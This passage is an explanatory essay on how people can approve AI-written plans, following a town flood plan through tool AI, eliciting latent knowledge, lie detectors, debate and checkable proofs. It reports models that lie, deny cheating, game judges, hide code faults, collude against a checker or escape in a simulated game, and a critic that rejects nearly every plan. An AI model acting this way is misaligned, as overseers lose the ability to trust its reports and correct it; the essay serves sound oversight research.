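Most of Christiano's first 10% comes from people locking in a poor view before they have finished thinking, perhaps by having their AI systems enforce it. He is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment for that reason. The insurance contract in the flood plan is a small commitment of this sort. A councillor who can't follow its terms can still insist on a clause that lets a later council cancel it.

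## Explaining the plan's consequences to the approver

The councillors could ask the system to explain the insurance contract before they insist on a way out of it. If the system has worked out what step 212 does to the next village, it ought to be able to tell the retired teacher, and the council could then judge the plan by its consequences. Researchers were arguing about whether this could work years before any AI system could have written the plan.

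### A map program for plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In one part, reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected a much safer kind of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

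Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could work the same way, as a "tool" rather than an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. A tool that needed more data would recommend collecting them. Karnofsky expected this to let people see the system's reasoning clearly, with no reason to fear deliberate deception. He noted that practically all software could already run this way.

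Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) objects that the summary is much harder to produce than it sounds. Suppose the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and predicts that any other move loses. Its reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has scored with a formula. Or suppose a system prints a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold into the right shape. A laboratory could make the protein and test it, but the council cannot test a thirty-year plan before approving it.

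Some chess moves have short explanations, such as "otherwise you lose your queen". A plan may have one too, but it may not, and the plans people most need help with are the least likely to have one.

The choice of plan also depends on how the system searches, because no planner can check every possibility. Anyone can count the moves in a Rubik's cube solution, but Yudkowsky points out that it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20. On a harder problem, the system will propose a decent plan that its methods happen to find easily. A list of the plan's merits therefore leaves out part of the reason the system proposed it.

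### What counts as a good summary

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. He points out that a real plan would consist of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type a long series of commands. The user can't tell from these instructions whether a plan would kill everyone or cure every disease, so they can reject the first and pick the second only if the plans are accurately summarized.

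The builders therefore need a rule for what makes a summary good. Armstrong suggests that a summary should be reasonably accurate, leave out irrelevant detail and not be written to seduce the reader, and that someone who could watch the whole future from outside should agree with it. The hard part is deciding what is irrelevant. A one-page summary of the flood plan has to omit nearly all of its consequences, and if the system has not learned that people care about the next village, it will leave out what happens there. To write a reliable rule, the builders would have to specify most of what people value, so Armstrong concludes that producing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

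Training a system on the summaries people prefer is a problem because people can't tell which summary is better if they don't understand what it summarises. The builder on the council can say which account of the pump rules is clearer, but not which is more accurate. People could check summaries of small problems, but a system that summarises those well may still do badly on plans that reshape the world. Armstrong accepts that spot checks would be better than nothing.

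Another problem, Armstrong argues, is that the system can describe a plan in any way at all if it correctly predicts that people won't carry it out. If the council votes for the buyout, it will never learn whether the system described the wall plan fairly.

Several readers replied that Armstrong was assuming an opaque system. One argued that Karnofsky had meant something more transparent and less powerful, and that many AI programs stored their knowledge in a form people could read. Another gave the example of a spam filter, whose engineers know why the method works and what to adjust even though nobody can follow the weight on every word. A third answered that only a few simple methods were even that clear, and that better filters separated spam from other mail along a boundary too complicated to describe.

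The sceptic was mostly right about how AI would be built, because developers now build their strongest systems from large neural networks that people can only partly interpret. But many of these systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. One of the readers in 2012 suggested monitoring a brain-like AI in a similar way, by recording its inner monologue.

### Agreement, accuracy and good results

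The builders could reward explanations for their effects instead of defining a good summary. They would then have to choose which effect to reward, and each obvious choice would cause problems.

One option is to reward the user's agreement. Armstrong considers the rule that people in the future should agree the summary was good. A plan can satisfy this rule by rewiring people's minds until they agree. A less exotic way is to leave out step 212, since councillors who never hear about the next village will find the plan easier to accept.

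Yudkowsky argues that rewarding the accuracy of the user's beliefs can still lead to harm, although it looks safer. He uses an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will unavoidably die soon, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The forecast was also accurate, but only because the patient read it.

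Less deadly forecasts can come true in the same way. If the system announces that the low bank will be derelict in ten years, owners will stop repairing their houses, shops will close and the prediction will be correct. If it announces that the neighbourhood will thrive, people may invest in it and make that prediction correct too. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between the two announcements.

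The builders could instead reward good results. A system trained this way may tell people something false if acting on it leads to what the system counts as a good outcome. It might say the walls are certain to fail, to frighten councillors into voting for the buyout. The council's approval then adds nothing if the system is right about which outcome is good, and the council has lost its chance to notice if the system is wrong. Rewarding the user's happiness is no better. Yudkowsky expects this would push the system to convince people to take drugs.

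A mixture of measures, including accuracy and results, might work better. For example, the answer to the patient would score well on accuracy but badly on results. But to include results, the builders would have to specify which results are good, which they had hoped to learn from the approver.

Yudkowsky allowed that showing people plans might turn out to be the best design. But he objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, and somebody still has to write a program that does what it describes. He also admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

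### Checking a plan by asking questions

In 2016, Yudkowsky described the wider problem in Arbital's entry on safe plan identification and verification. The system has to work out what counts as finishing the task from the user's examples, instructions and answers to its queries. The user then questions the system about its plan before accepting it.

The system needs some idea of which kinds of world would be acceptable once the task is done, though the user doesn't have to describe an ideal one. It might also favour plans that change little else, or flag cases that its examples leave ambiguous. If the council has only given examples about houses, the system should ask whether it may flood farmland. The entry sets aside other problems, such as how to build the system and how to make it accept correction.

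A system could do all of this and find a safe plan that the user still had no good reason to accept. The user can get a reason by asking questions, without anyone having to follow all 600 steps. If a councillor asks "Will this plan put water in anyone else's house?", a one-word answer is enough, as long as it is true.

### The diamond in the SmartVault

Most of the report by Christiano and colleagues is about how to get a true reply. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI system operates the machines. Its main component is a predictor, which takes some camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage. The system learns to predict their ratings, searches for the actions that lead to the footage it expects them to rate highest, and carries those actions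 out.

People can use this system without understanding the plan's actions, since they only have to look at the predicted footage. However, the footage would also show a safe diamond if the plan replaced the diamond with a convincing fake or tampered with the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors indefinitely to keep up with the system meant to guard the diamond.

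The predictor's calculations must represent the truth somewhere, because it could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft without accounting for the fake or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without finding out how the trick worked. Training a reporter to answer truthfully is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

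To show what could go wrong, they suppose that the predictor and the people each have a model of the world made of linked variables. The people's model has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's model may have no such variable and might instead record what is at every point in space.

A reporter called the *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the people's terms. Another possible reporter, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage.

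| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | A diamond | It's there | It's there |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | It's gone | It's gone |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | What looks like a diamond | It's gone | It's there |

People can supply correct answers for the first two cases, so developers would train the reporter on cases like these. Both reporters answer them all correctly, so these cases provide no basis for choosing between the two. The reporters would answer differently about the fake, but people can't tell that it is a fake, so they can't label it correctly. If people label it anyway, they will call it a diamond, and training will favour the human simulator because it gives the same wrong answer.

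The council could run into this problem even after its system correctly answers 500 test questions about past floods. The system may be answering from its own information or predicting what a well-informed councillor would believe. The two methods give different answers when the council asks about the next village, which a well-informed councillor wrongly believes will stay dry.

### Trying to rule out the human simulator

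Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail.

In one proposal, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose people could think of 100 security flaws in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers will get some training cases wrong, but one that imitates a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws will get them right. Even that reporter would miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to any human.

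The builder can reply by having AI assistants teach people the physics. This is the most direct attempt to supply the missing understanding, and Christiano and colleagues generously assume that the assistants are honest. But they worry that a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might take much less compute to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If this is true in general, people who insist on explanations will always understand less than the best available predictor.

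Other proposals give the direct translator an advantage in training. Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator needs a model of everything people believe. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human beliefs doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the translator could be the more complicated of the two. Developers could also compare answers across similar cases. If a reporter's answers indicate tampering when a fake screen has a visible rip, but not in an almost identical case without the rip, the reporter is simulating what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, but they consider this argument far from conclusive.

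The game is deliberately strict. A single conceivable failure defeats a proposal, so a defeat doesn't show that real systems will become human simulators. The report leaves open which reporter ordinary training would produce, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. For an approver, a reporter's good record on questions people can check is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't.

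### Questions people don't know how to ask

Even a perfect direct translator has to answer in terms that people already use. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers questions, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", that already mean something to the person and would have a clear answer for anyone who could see what was happening. They accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

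One example is an AI system that knows viruses cause flu but works for people who blame miasma, or bad air. The system doesn't have to teach them about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the usual way, it can say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever actually causes that pattern of illness. If somebody poisoned the guests, it must not blame miasma. The people would then learn that this wasn't the usual illness, but they still wouldn't know enough to make a vaccine.

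A system might predict life in the town using patterns in group behaviour that no sociologist has noticed. By asking it narrow questions, the council could learn how many people will live there, whether the shops will be open and whether anyone will have been poisoned. But the council won't learn about the plan's most important effect if people have no concept for it.

Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely, because people who are safe can leave the harder questions to wiser successors, as in their chain of delegates. They argue that if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. Checking for this is a reasonable way to catch disasters, but it is much less helpful for choosing between two tolerable flood plans, where everyone survives and the council still has to decide what the old neighbourhood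 is worth.

### How truthfully models report what they know

Current models often have knowledge that they don't report. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models that their developers had trained to censor certain topics. The models often gave false answers on these topics, but when asked to judge their own answers, they identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. Several techniques made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated the falsehoods.

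Models can also misreport their own conduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked. However, some kinds of summary have rapidly become more honest. In a test of code summaries, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6 (Digital Applied, 2026).

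OpenAI has tried training models to confess. After its main answer, the model writes a report on whether it did what the user asked. A judge, which is another AI model, scores this report only for honesty, and admitting to a failure doesn't reduce the score for the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes a test in which a model had to write sentences of specified lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

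Barak and colleagues think this happened because telling the truth was easier. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest admission earns more whenever the judge accepts it more than half the time. A judge that can't count the words in a whole letter can still check one sentence when the model points to it. The same could apply to step 212, because an engineer who knows where to look can check the water levels. However, models confess less reliably when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose, and they may not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. A confession would also be hard to score if the judge couldn't check the problem even after the model pointed it out.

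Other researchers try to detect lies without relying on the model's cooperation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to conceal things. One model believed its user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it denied knowing the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used the models' internal signals or answer probabilities had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were simply told to lie, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

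A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This is encouraging, but Cooney and colleagues warn that the test favoured this detector, because they had used the same written reasoning to confirm what the models believed. Some circularity of this kind is hard to avoid, because researchers can only test a lie detector on lies they have already identified in another way, so the best-hidden lies never enter the test. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

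*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to recognise their own lies. For the kinds of lie used in training, the models ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer about 95% of the time, up from 60% before training. For other kinds, they did so 70–75% of the time. ELK describes this difficulty, although here the researchers could still check the answers for both kinds of lie.

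An explanation can be false without being a lie. In one test by Hopkins and colleagues, earlier examples taught a model to associate a star with the correct answer. The model was then asked how scientists should record data on fish populations. It chose a wrong answer that had a star next to it, and justified the choice by talking about comparing measurements. The researchers suggest that whatever produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's effect. For the same reason, even a sincere system could give the council a false account of why it chose the buyout plan, so it is safer to ask what the plan will do than why the system chose it.

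*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal one. This is meant to get the model to use knowledge that no actual evaluator could have checked. But the model might instead predict what an extremely careful person would believe, like the reporter that checks all 100 security flaws but misses the unknown physics.

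*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives a model a question with several possible answers and uses its internal states to identify the one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method scored between 0.70 and 0.87, where chance was 0.25. The council could use a similar method to check where the model expects the water to go, but this could only reveal that the model expects it to reach the next village if that village were among the listed answers.

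## Helping the approver with critics, debaters and checkable proofs

Even a perfectly truthful system may not mention the next village unless somebody thinks to ask about it. A second AI system could ask. It would search the plan for faults and show the council what it found, and the councillors would only have to decide whether each fault was real. It could also help approvers keep pace with the system that wrote the plan. All of this assumes that checking an answer is much easier than producing one, which researchers dispute.

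### Is checking easier than producing?

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute, even if solving it took an hour. The council could safely use a system much cleverer than itself if the system's plans were as easy to check, but Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, argues that they aren't. A powerful system considers options that people would never think of, and its plans act on a world that people only partly understand. Yudkowsky argues that people could work out every effect of a system's plan in advance only if the system were much weaker than they are in that field.

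The list also includes the example of showing an air conditioner's design to somebody in the thirteenth century. They could study every pipe and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that people can't safely confine a superintelligence, since it might manipulate them by methods they wouldn't understand even if they saw them. The example applies equally to the flood plan.

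Christiano replied the same year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, that the claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that checking is "much, much easier" than producing in virtually every field of research and development. Recognising a good theory in physics is easier than inventing one, and testing a computer chip is easier than designing it. He also expected AI systems to become useful at spotting problems in ideas before the systems became catastrophically dangerous.

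Testing a chip is easy because you can switch it on. The thirteenth-century reader could also test the air conditioner by having somebody build it and standing in front of it. They would learn that it cools the room, but not that the gas inside might damage the ozone layer. The council can't run even this limited test on a thirty-year plan.

Checking a plan or proof can also be too hard, even when it is easier than producing one. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw for eleven years. Kempe's mistake was unintentional, whereas a system that gains from approval may hide its errors and make them harder to find. The council would therefore need help with the checking as well.

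### Splitting the question

Suppose the council asks whether step 212, the new starting level for the eastern pumps, will flood any houses outside the town. None of the councillors can answer that, but they can split it into smaller questions.

1. How much water will the pumps push out during a week of heavy rain?
2. How much can the channel beside the road carry away?
3. Where will the rest go?

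An engineer can answer the first question from the pump manual, the builder can answer the second by measuring the channel, and anyone who can read a contour map can answer the third. None of them needs to understand the whole plan. Suppose the pumps push out 3 cubic metres a second and the channel carries 2. The surplus comes to about 600,000 cubic metres over the week, and the map shows that it will run downhill to the next village.

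This method is called decomposition. If a piece is still too hard, somebody splits it again, and AI systems can answer most of the pieces. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes how developers could train a model this way. They first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers harder questions by handing parts of them to the model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. Repeating this many times should produce a model that imitates a very large team. This is the idea behind Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification.

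If each question splits into four, there are 1,024 questions after five rounds, and a single wrong answer can spoil the result. Somebody also has to choose the right questions. If the council had asked only about the pumps and the channel, it would have learned that there was a surplus but not who would get it.

### Letting two systems argue

In debate, the person has to settle only one of those 1,024 small questions. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and at each stage they narrow the argument to a single claim they disagree on. They stop when the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's verdict decides which system wins. Developers use the wins and losses to train both systems.

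In a debate about step 212, one system argues that the step is harmless because the channel can carry all the water. The other accepts the pump figures but points out that the water has to go through a culvert under the road. The first replies that the culvert is two metres wide on the county map. The second answers that the county has since replaced it with a narrower pipe. A councillor can now settle the matter by measuring the pipe with a tape measure, without knowing anything about the pump rules or the other 599 steps.

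*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it, and the outcome of their argument depends on which version of a code library the company is running.

An honest debater should have an advantage because a false conclusion has to rest on at least one false claim, which the honest debater can attack. Irving, Christiano and Amodei formalized this idea and proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a person with very little can judge the answers to problems far too large to work through alone.

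But the tape measure only shows which system was right about the culvert. To conclude that the whole step is safe or unsafe, the council has to assume that each system attacked the other's weakest point. The systems might cooperate instead. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI system that checks another's designs, where the checker's secret goal is to make paperclips and the designer's is to make staples. The designer could offer the checker half the universe in return for letting a dangerous design through. Even without cooperating, two systems with the same training may both overlook the next village.

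### When nobody can find the error

A debate can also fail when the honest debater knows that the other side's argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano ran into this when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges (*Debate update*, 2020). The questions were about physics, such as how an iceberg or a ball on a string behaves.

The dishonest debaters cheated in several ways, and the researchers found remedies for most of them. Some debaters dodged questions, so the researchers made everyone set out their claims in a fixed format. Others made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning later. For debates between AI systems, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the arguments made since and so can't fit its answers to them.

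They had no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had managed to factor. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors. A dishonest debater can still deny this by choosing some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

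The same thing could happen with the road. Suppose the totals available to both systems show that more water enters the eastern drains than leaves them, so some must escape somewhere. The dishonest system divides the road into 1,000 stretches and claims that each one will stay dry. The honest system can only reply that at least one of these claims is wrong. If a councillor asks about a stretch at random, it will almost certainly be dry. The dishonest system insists that the totals must contain a mistake, which sounds as reasonable as the honest system's reply.

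Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably see through the RSA trick, because the honest proof is much easier to check than the search for factors. They were more worried about physics, where, for every question they studied, they could build obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater will either be defending something true or have made many false claims that nobody has caught.

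Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. The researchers wrote out less than half of some honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on an individual claim. Experts can have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer they can't justify in steps a layperson could follow, because some of their confidence comes from experience.

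Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose its flaws. If one wrong step out of 1,000 ruins the argument, checking 50 steps at random will find it 5% of the time. If the argument fails only when at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong, 50 random checks will catch an error more than 99% of the time. The flood plan is closer to the first case because its steps are linked.

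### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this with prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side can win without finding the error. One AI system, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator.

1. Alice gives an answer and breaks it into a few claims that would together establish it.
2. Bob gives a probability for each claim.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
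4. Alice breaks that claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those. If the new estimates don't agree with his old one, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the error and loses them for getting it backwards.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's probability was from the person's verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The points available increase each round, so an honest Alice can make up for early losses once the person rules against Bob.

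Suppose Alice falsely claims that the road will stay dry. She divides it into four stretches, one of which will flood, and neither system knows which. Bob answers that exactly one will flood and gives each a 25% chance, which implies that Alice's conclusion is false. If she picks a stretch and says that 25% is too high, she gains 0.25 points the three times in four that it stays dry and loses 0.75 the one time it floods, so on average she gains nothing.

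If the road will stay dry and Alice knows it, she gains 0.25 points every time she makes the same complaint. The rules therefore reward her for making claims whose parts she can judge.

The proof that an honest Alice wins relies on two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

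ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance. A plan with 600 steps that must all work has a ρ of 600, so a 1% doubt about each step leaves no guarantee at all.

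Bob can defeat a fragile argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject a good argument than accept a bad one. The council could therefore turn down a sound flood plan because its parts depend too closely on each other.

The theorem's upper bound on how much computation Bob needs grows by a factor of eight with each extra claim in a round, so in practice Alice can make only a few claims at a time. The theorem shows that Bob has a feasible strategy, but its method for constructing that strategy requires the correct answers, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it gives less assurance to a council that has only one flood plan.

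### How far ahead the system can be

Engineers can say how often an aircraft is likely to crash, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, wanted similar figures for weaker AI models supervising stronger ones. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

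1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. General ability helps more in some games than in others, so each model had a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and a separate rating for each of its two roles in each game. The researchers estimated how often supervision would succeed when the strongest model's general rating was 400 points above the first Guard's, allowing for intermediate steps in which a supervised model becomes the Guard for a stronger one.

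| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading an argument between two models | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with other villagers which player is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did far better than the other games, but a coin toss would pick the correct side of a single debate half the time. The debate questions also had known answers. Searching a flood plan for a dangerous step is more like Backdoor Code, where supervision usually failed. As general ability rose, the attackers in that game improved faster than the Guards, mainly because more of their hidden faults worked. Stronger models were no better at hiding the faults.

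Wargames is the only one of the four in which the winner depends on the consequences of a plan, but a language model made up those consequences during the game. No people took part in any of the games. The debate results also assume that the two debaters don't collude.

A critic can also help a weak judge while a model is learning to persuade it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve competition-style maths problems, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from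 the correct answers.

In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, which impressed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem whether or not the solution was right. A council with such a critic would refuse almost every plan, good or bad. Word limits of up to 150 words fixed the critic's behaviour, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault properly.

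The judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it was much better placed than the councillors. Kenton and colleagues note that in Elasky and colleagues (2026), debate between models without special training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### People judging with AI debaters

The experiment most relevant to a council used human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported early research. By design, about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had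 never existed.

People in one group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. Another group talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for a true statement in some sessions and a false one in others.

| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
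| Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differed by about nine points, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each condition. The result is encouraging, but judges who were right 57.6% of the time would still make many mistakes on the council's behalf.

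Carro and colleagues also reanalysed their data by combining people's answers into group votes. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving confident people more weight brought the final figure to 65.3%. Discussing the question in small groups after reading the debate didn't improve accuracy. Councillors might therefore do better to read the arguments and vote separately, although the groups in the study didn't actually make decisions this way.

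People who were more confident after the debate were also more often right. Among people who read debates and judged alone or in groups, 61.3% of answers were correct, rising to 74% for answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In the betting experiments, by contrast, people felt as sure of the preferences they later contradicted as of the ones they kept. One difference is that the questions about aircraft had correct answers.

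Replacing people with AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A town that used a small model to judge the debate to save the councillors' time could end up with worse decisions.

A question about the width of a culvert is quite similar to the ones in this study because somebody can look up the answer. A question about the town in thirty years differs because the answer isn't available yet, and two debaters could give the council different forecasts that both turn out to be wrong. In the study, one of the two statements was always true.

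### Accepting a proof without understanding it

Mathematicians can now accept some results with very good reason without following the proof. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. The proof can be millions of lines long and come from an AI system that nobody trusts. A reader only needs to trust the checking program and understand the statement being proved, including its definitions and assumptions.

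A statement can be simple even when its proof is hard. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface, and he conjectured an upper limit. A teenager can understand the question. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Very few people can follow the disproof. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that it uses advanced algebra from a distant part of mathematics.

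Nine mathematicians checked the argument by hand and published their own account of it on the same day. Park also describes two attempts to put the argument into Lean, which show how carefully people have to read a checked statement. In one, an automated system lacked some of the necessary algebra and filled the gaps with placeholders that satisfied the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed its version by assuming the two deepest results the argument relies on, so the computer checked only that the disproof follows if those results are true.

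Park recommends that AI systems present the most important claims behind their decisions in a form a computer can check. This would suit some parts of the flood plan. A system could prove that the pump software never starts the eastern pumps while the outlet gate is shut, or that its insurance formula never pays out less than a stated minimum. The council could accept both claims without reading the proofs.

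But the council mainly wants to know whether the town will be better off, and nobody can write that down precisely enough for a computer to check. The statement would have to define "better off", which means settling what the old neighbourhood is worth. It would also need a mathematical description of the river, the weather and what people will do, and the computer can't check whether that description is accurate. If the description includes a culvert that the county has since replaced, the village could flood even though the proof is valid. Park warns more generally that a valid proof can have false premises, the wrong objective or a badly specified question.

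Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. In the flood plan, Lean could check the calculation that turns rainfall into water levels, and debate could be used for the claims about the culvert. Somebody would still have to choose which statements to prove. The French doctors in Panama could have proved that ants can't cross a bowl of water and still not known that the mosquitoes breeding in it spread disease.

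## Preventing the choice of plans that only look good

Critics, debaters and proof checkers all assess a plan after it is submitted, but how the system chose the plan also matters. If the system wrote a single flood plan and submitted it, the councillors are no more likely to misjudge it than any other plan. If it wrote 10,000 and submitted the one it expected them to like best, it may well have picked one they overrate, because a plan can rank first by being overrated.

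In an auction, people bid according to their own estimates of an item's value, so the winner is often the person who overestimated it most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) finds the same "winner's curse" in best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. As N grows, that answer's score is more likely to be too high.

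### An approver who is right 999 times in 1,000

Suppose ordinary flood plans are worth between 0 and 100 points to the town, with every value equally likely, and the councillors rate all of them correctly. One plan in 1,000 is a disaster worth −1,000 points, but the councillors rate it above every ordinary plan. They are still excellent judges by any normal standard, since they would rate 100 randomly drawn plans without a mistake about nine times out of ten.

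Now the system draws N plans at random and submits the one that the councillors would rate highest. It submits a disaster whenever there is at least one among the N, which has a probability of

1 − 0.999ᴺ

| Plans considered | Chance of submitting a disaster | Average worth to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 10 | 1% | 80 |
| 100 | 10% | −6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −596 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | −1,000 |

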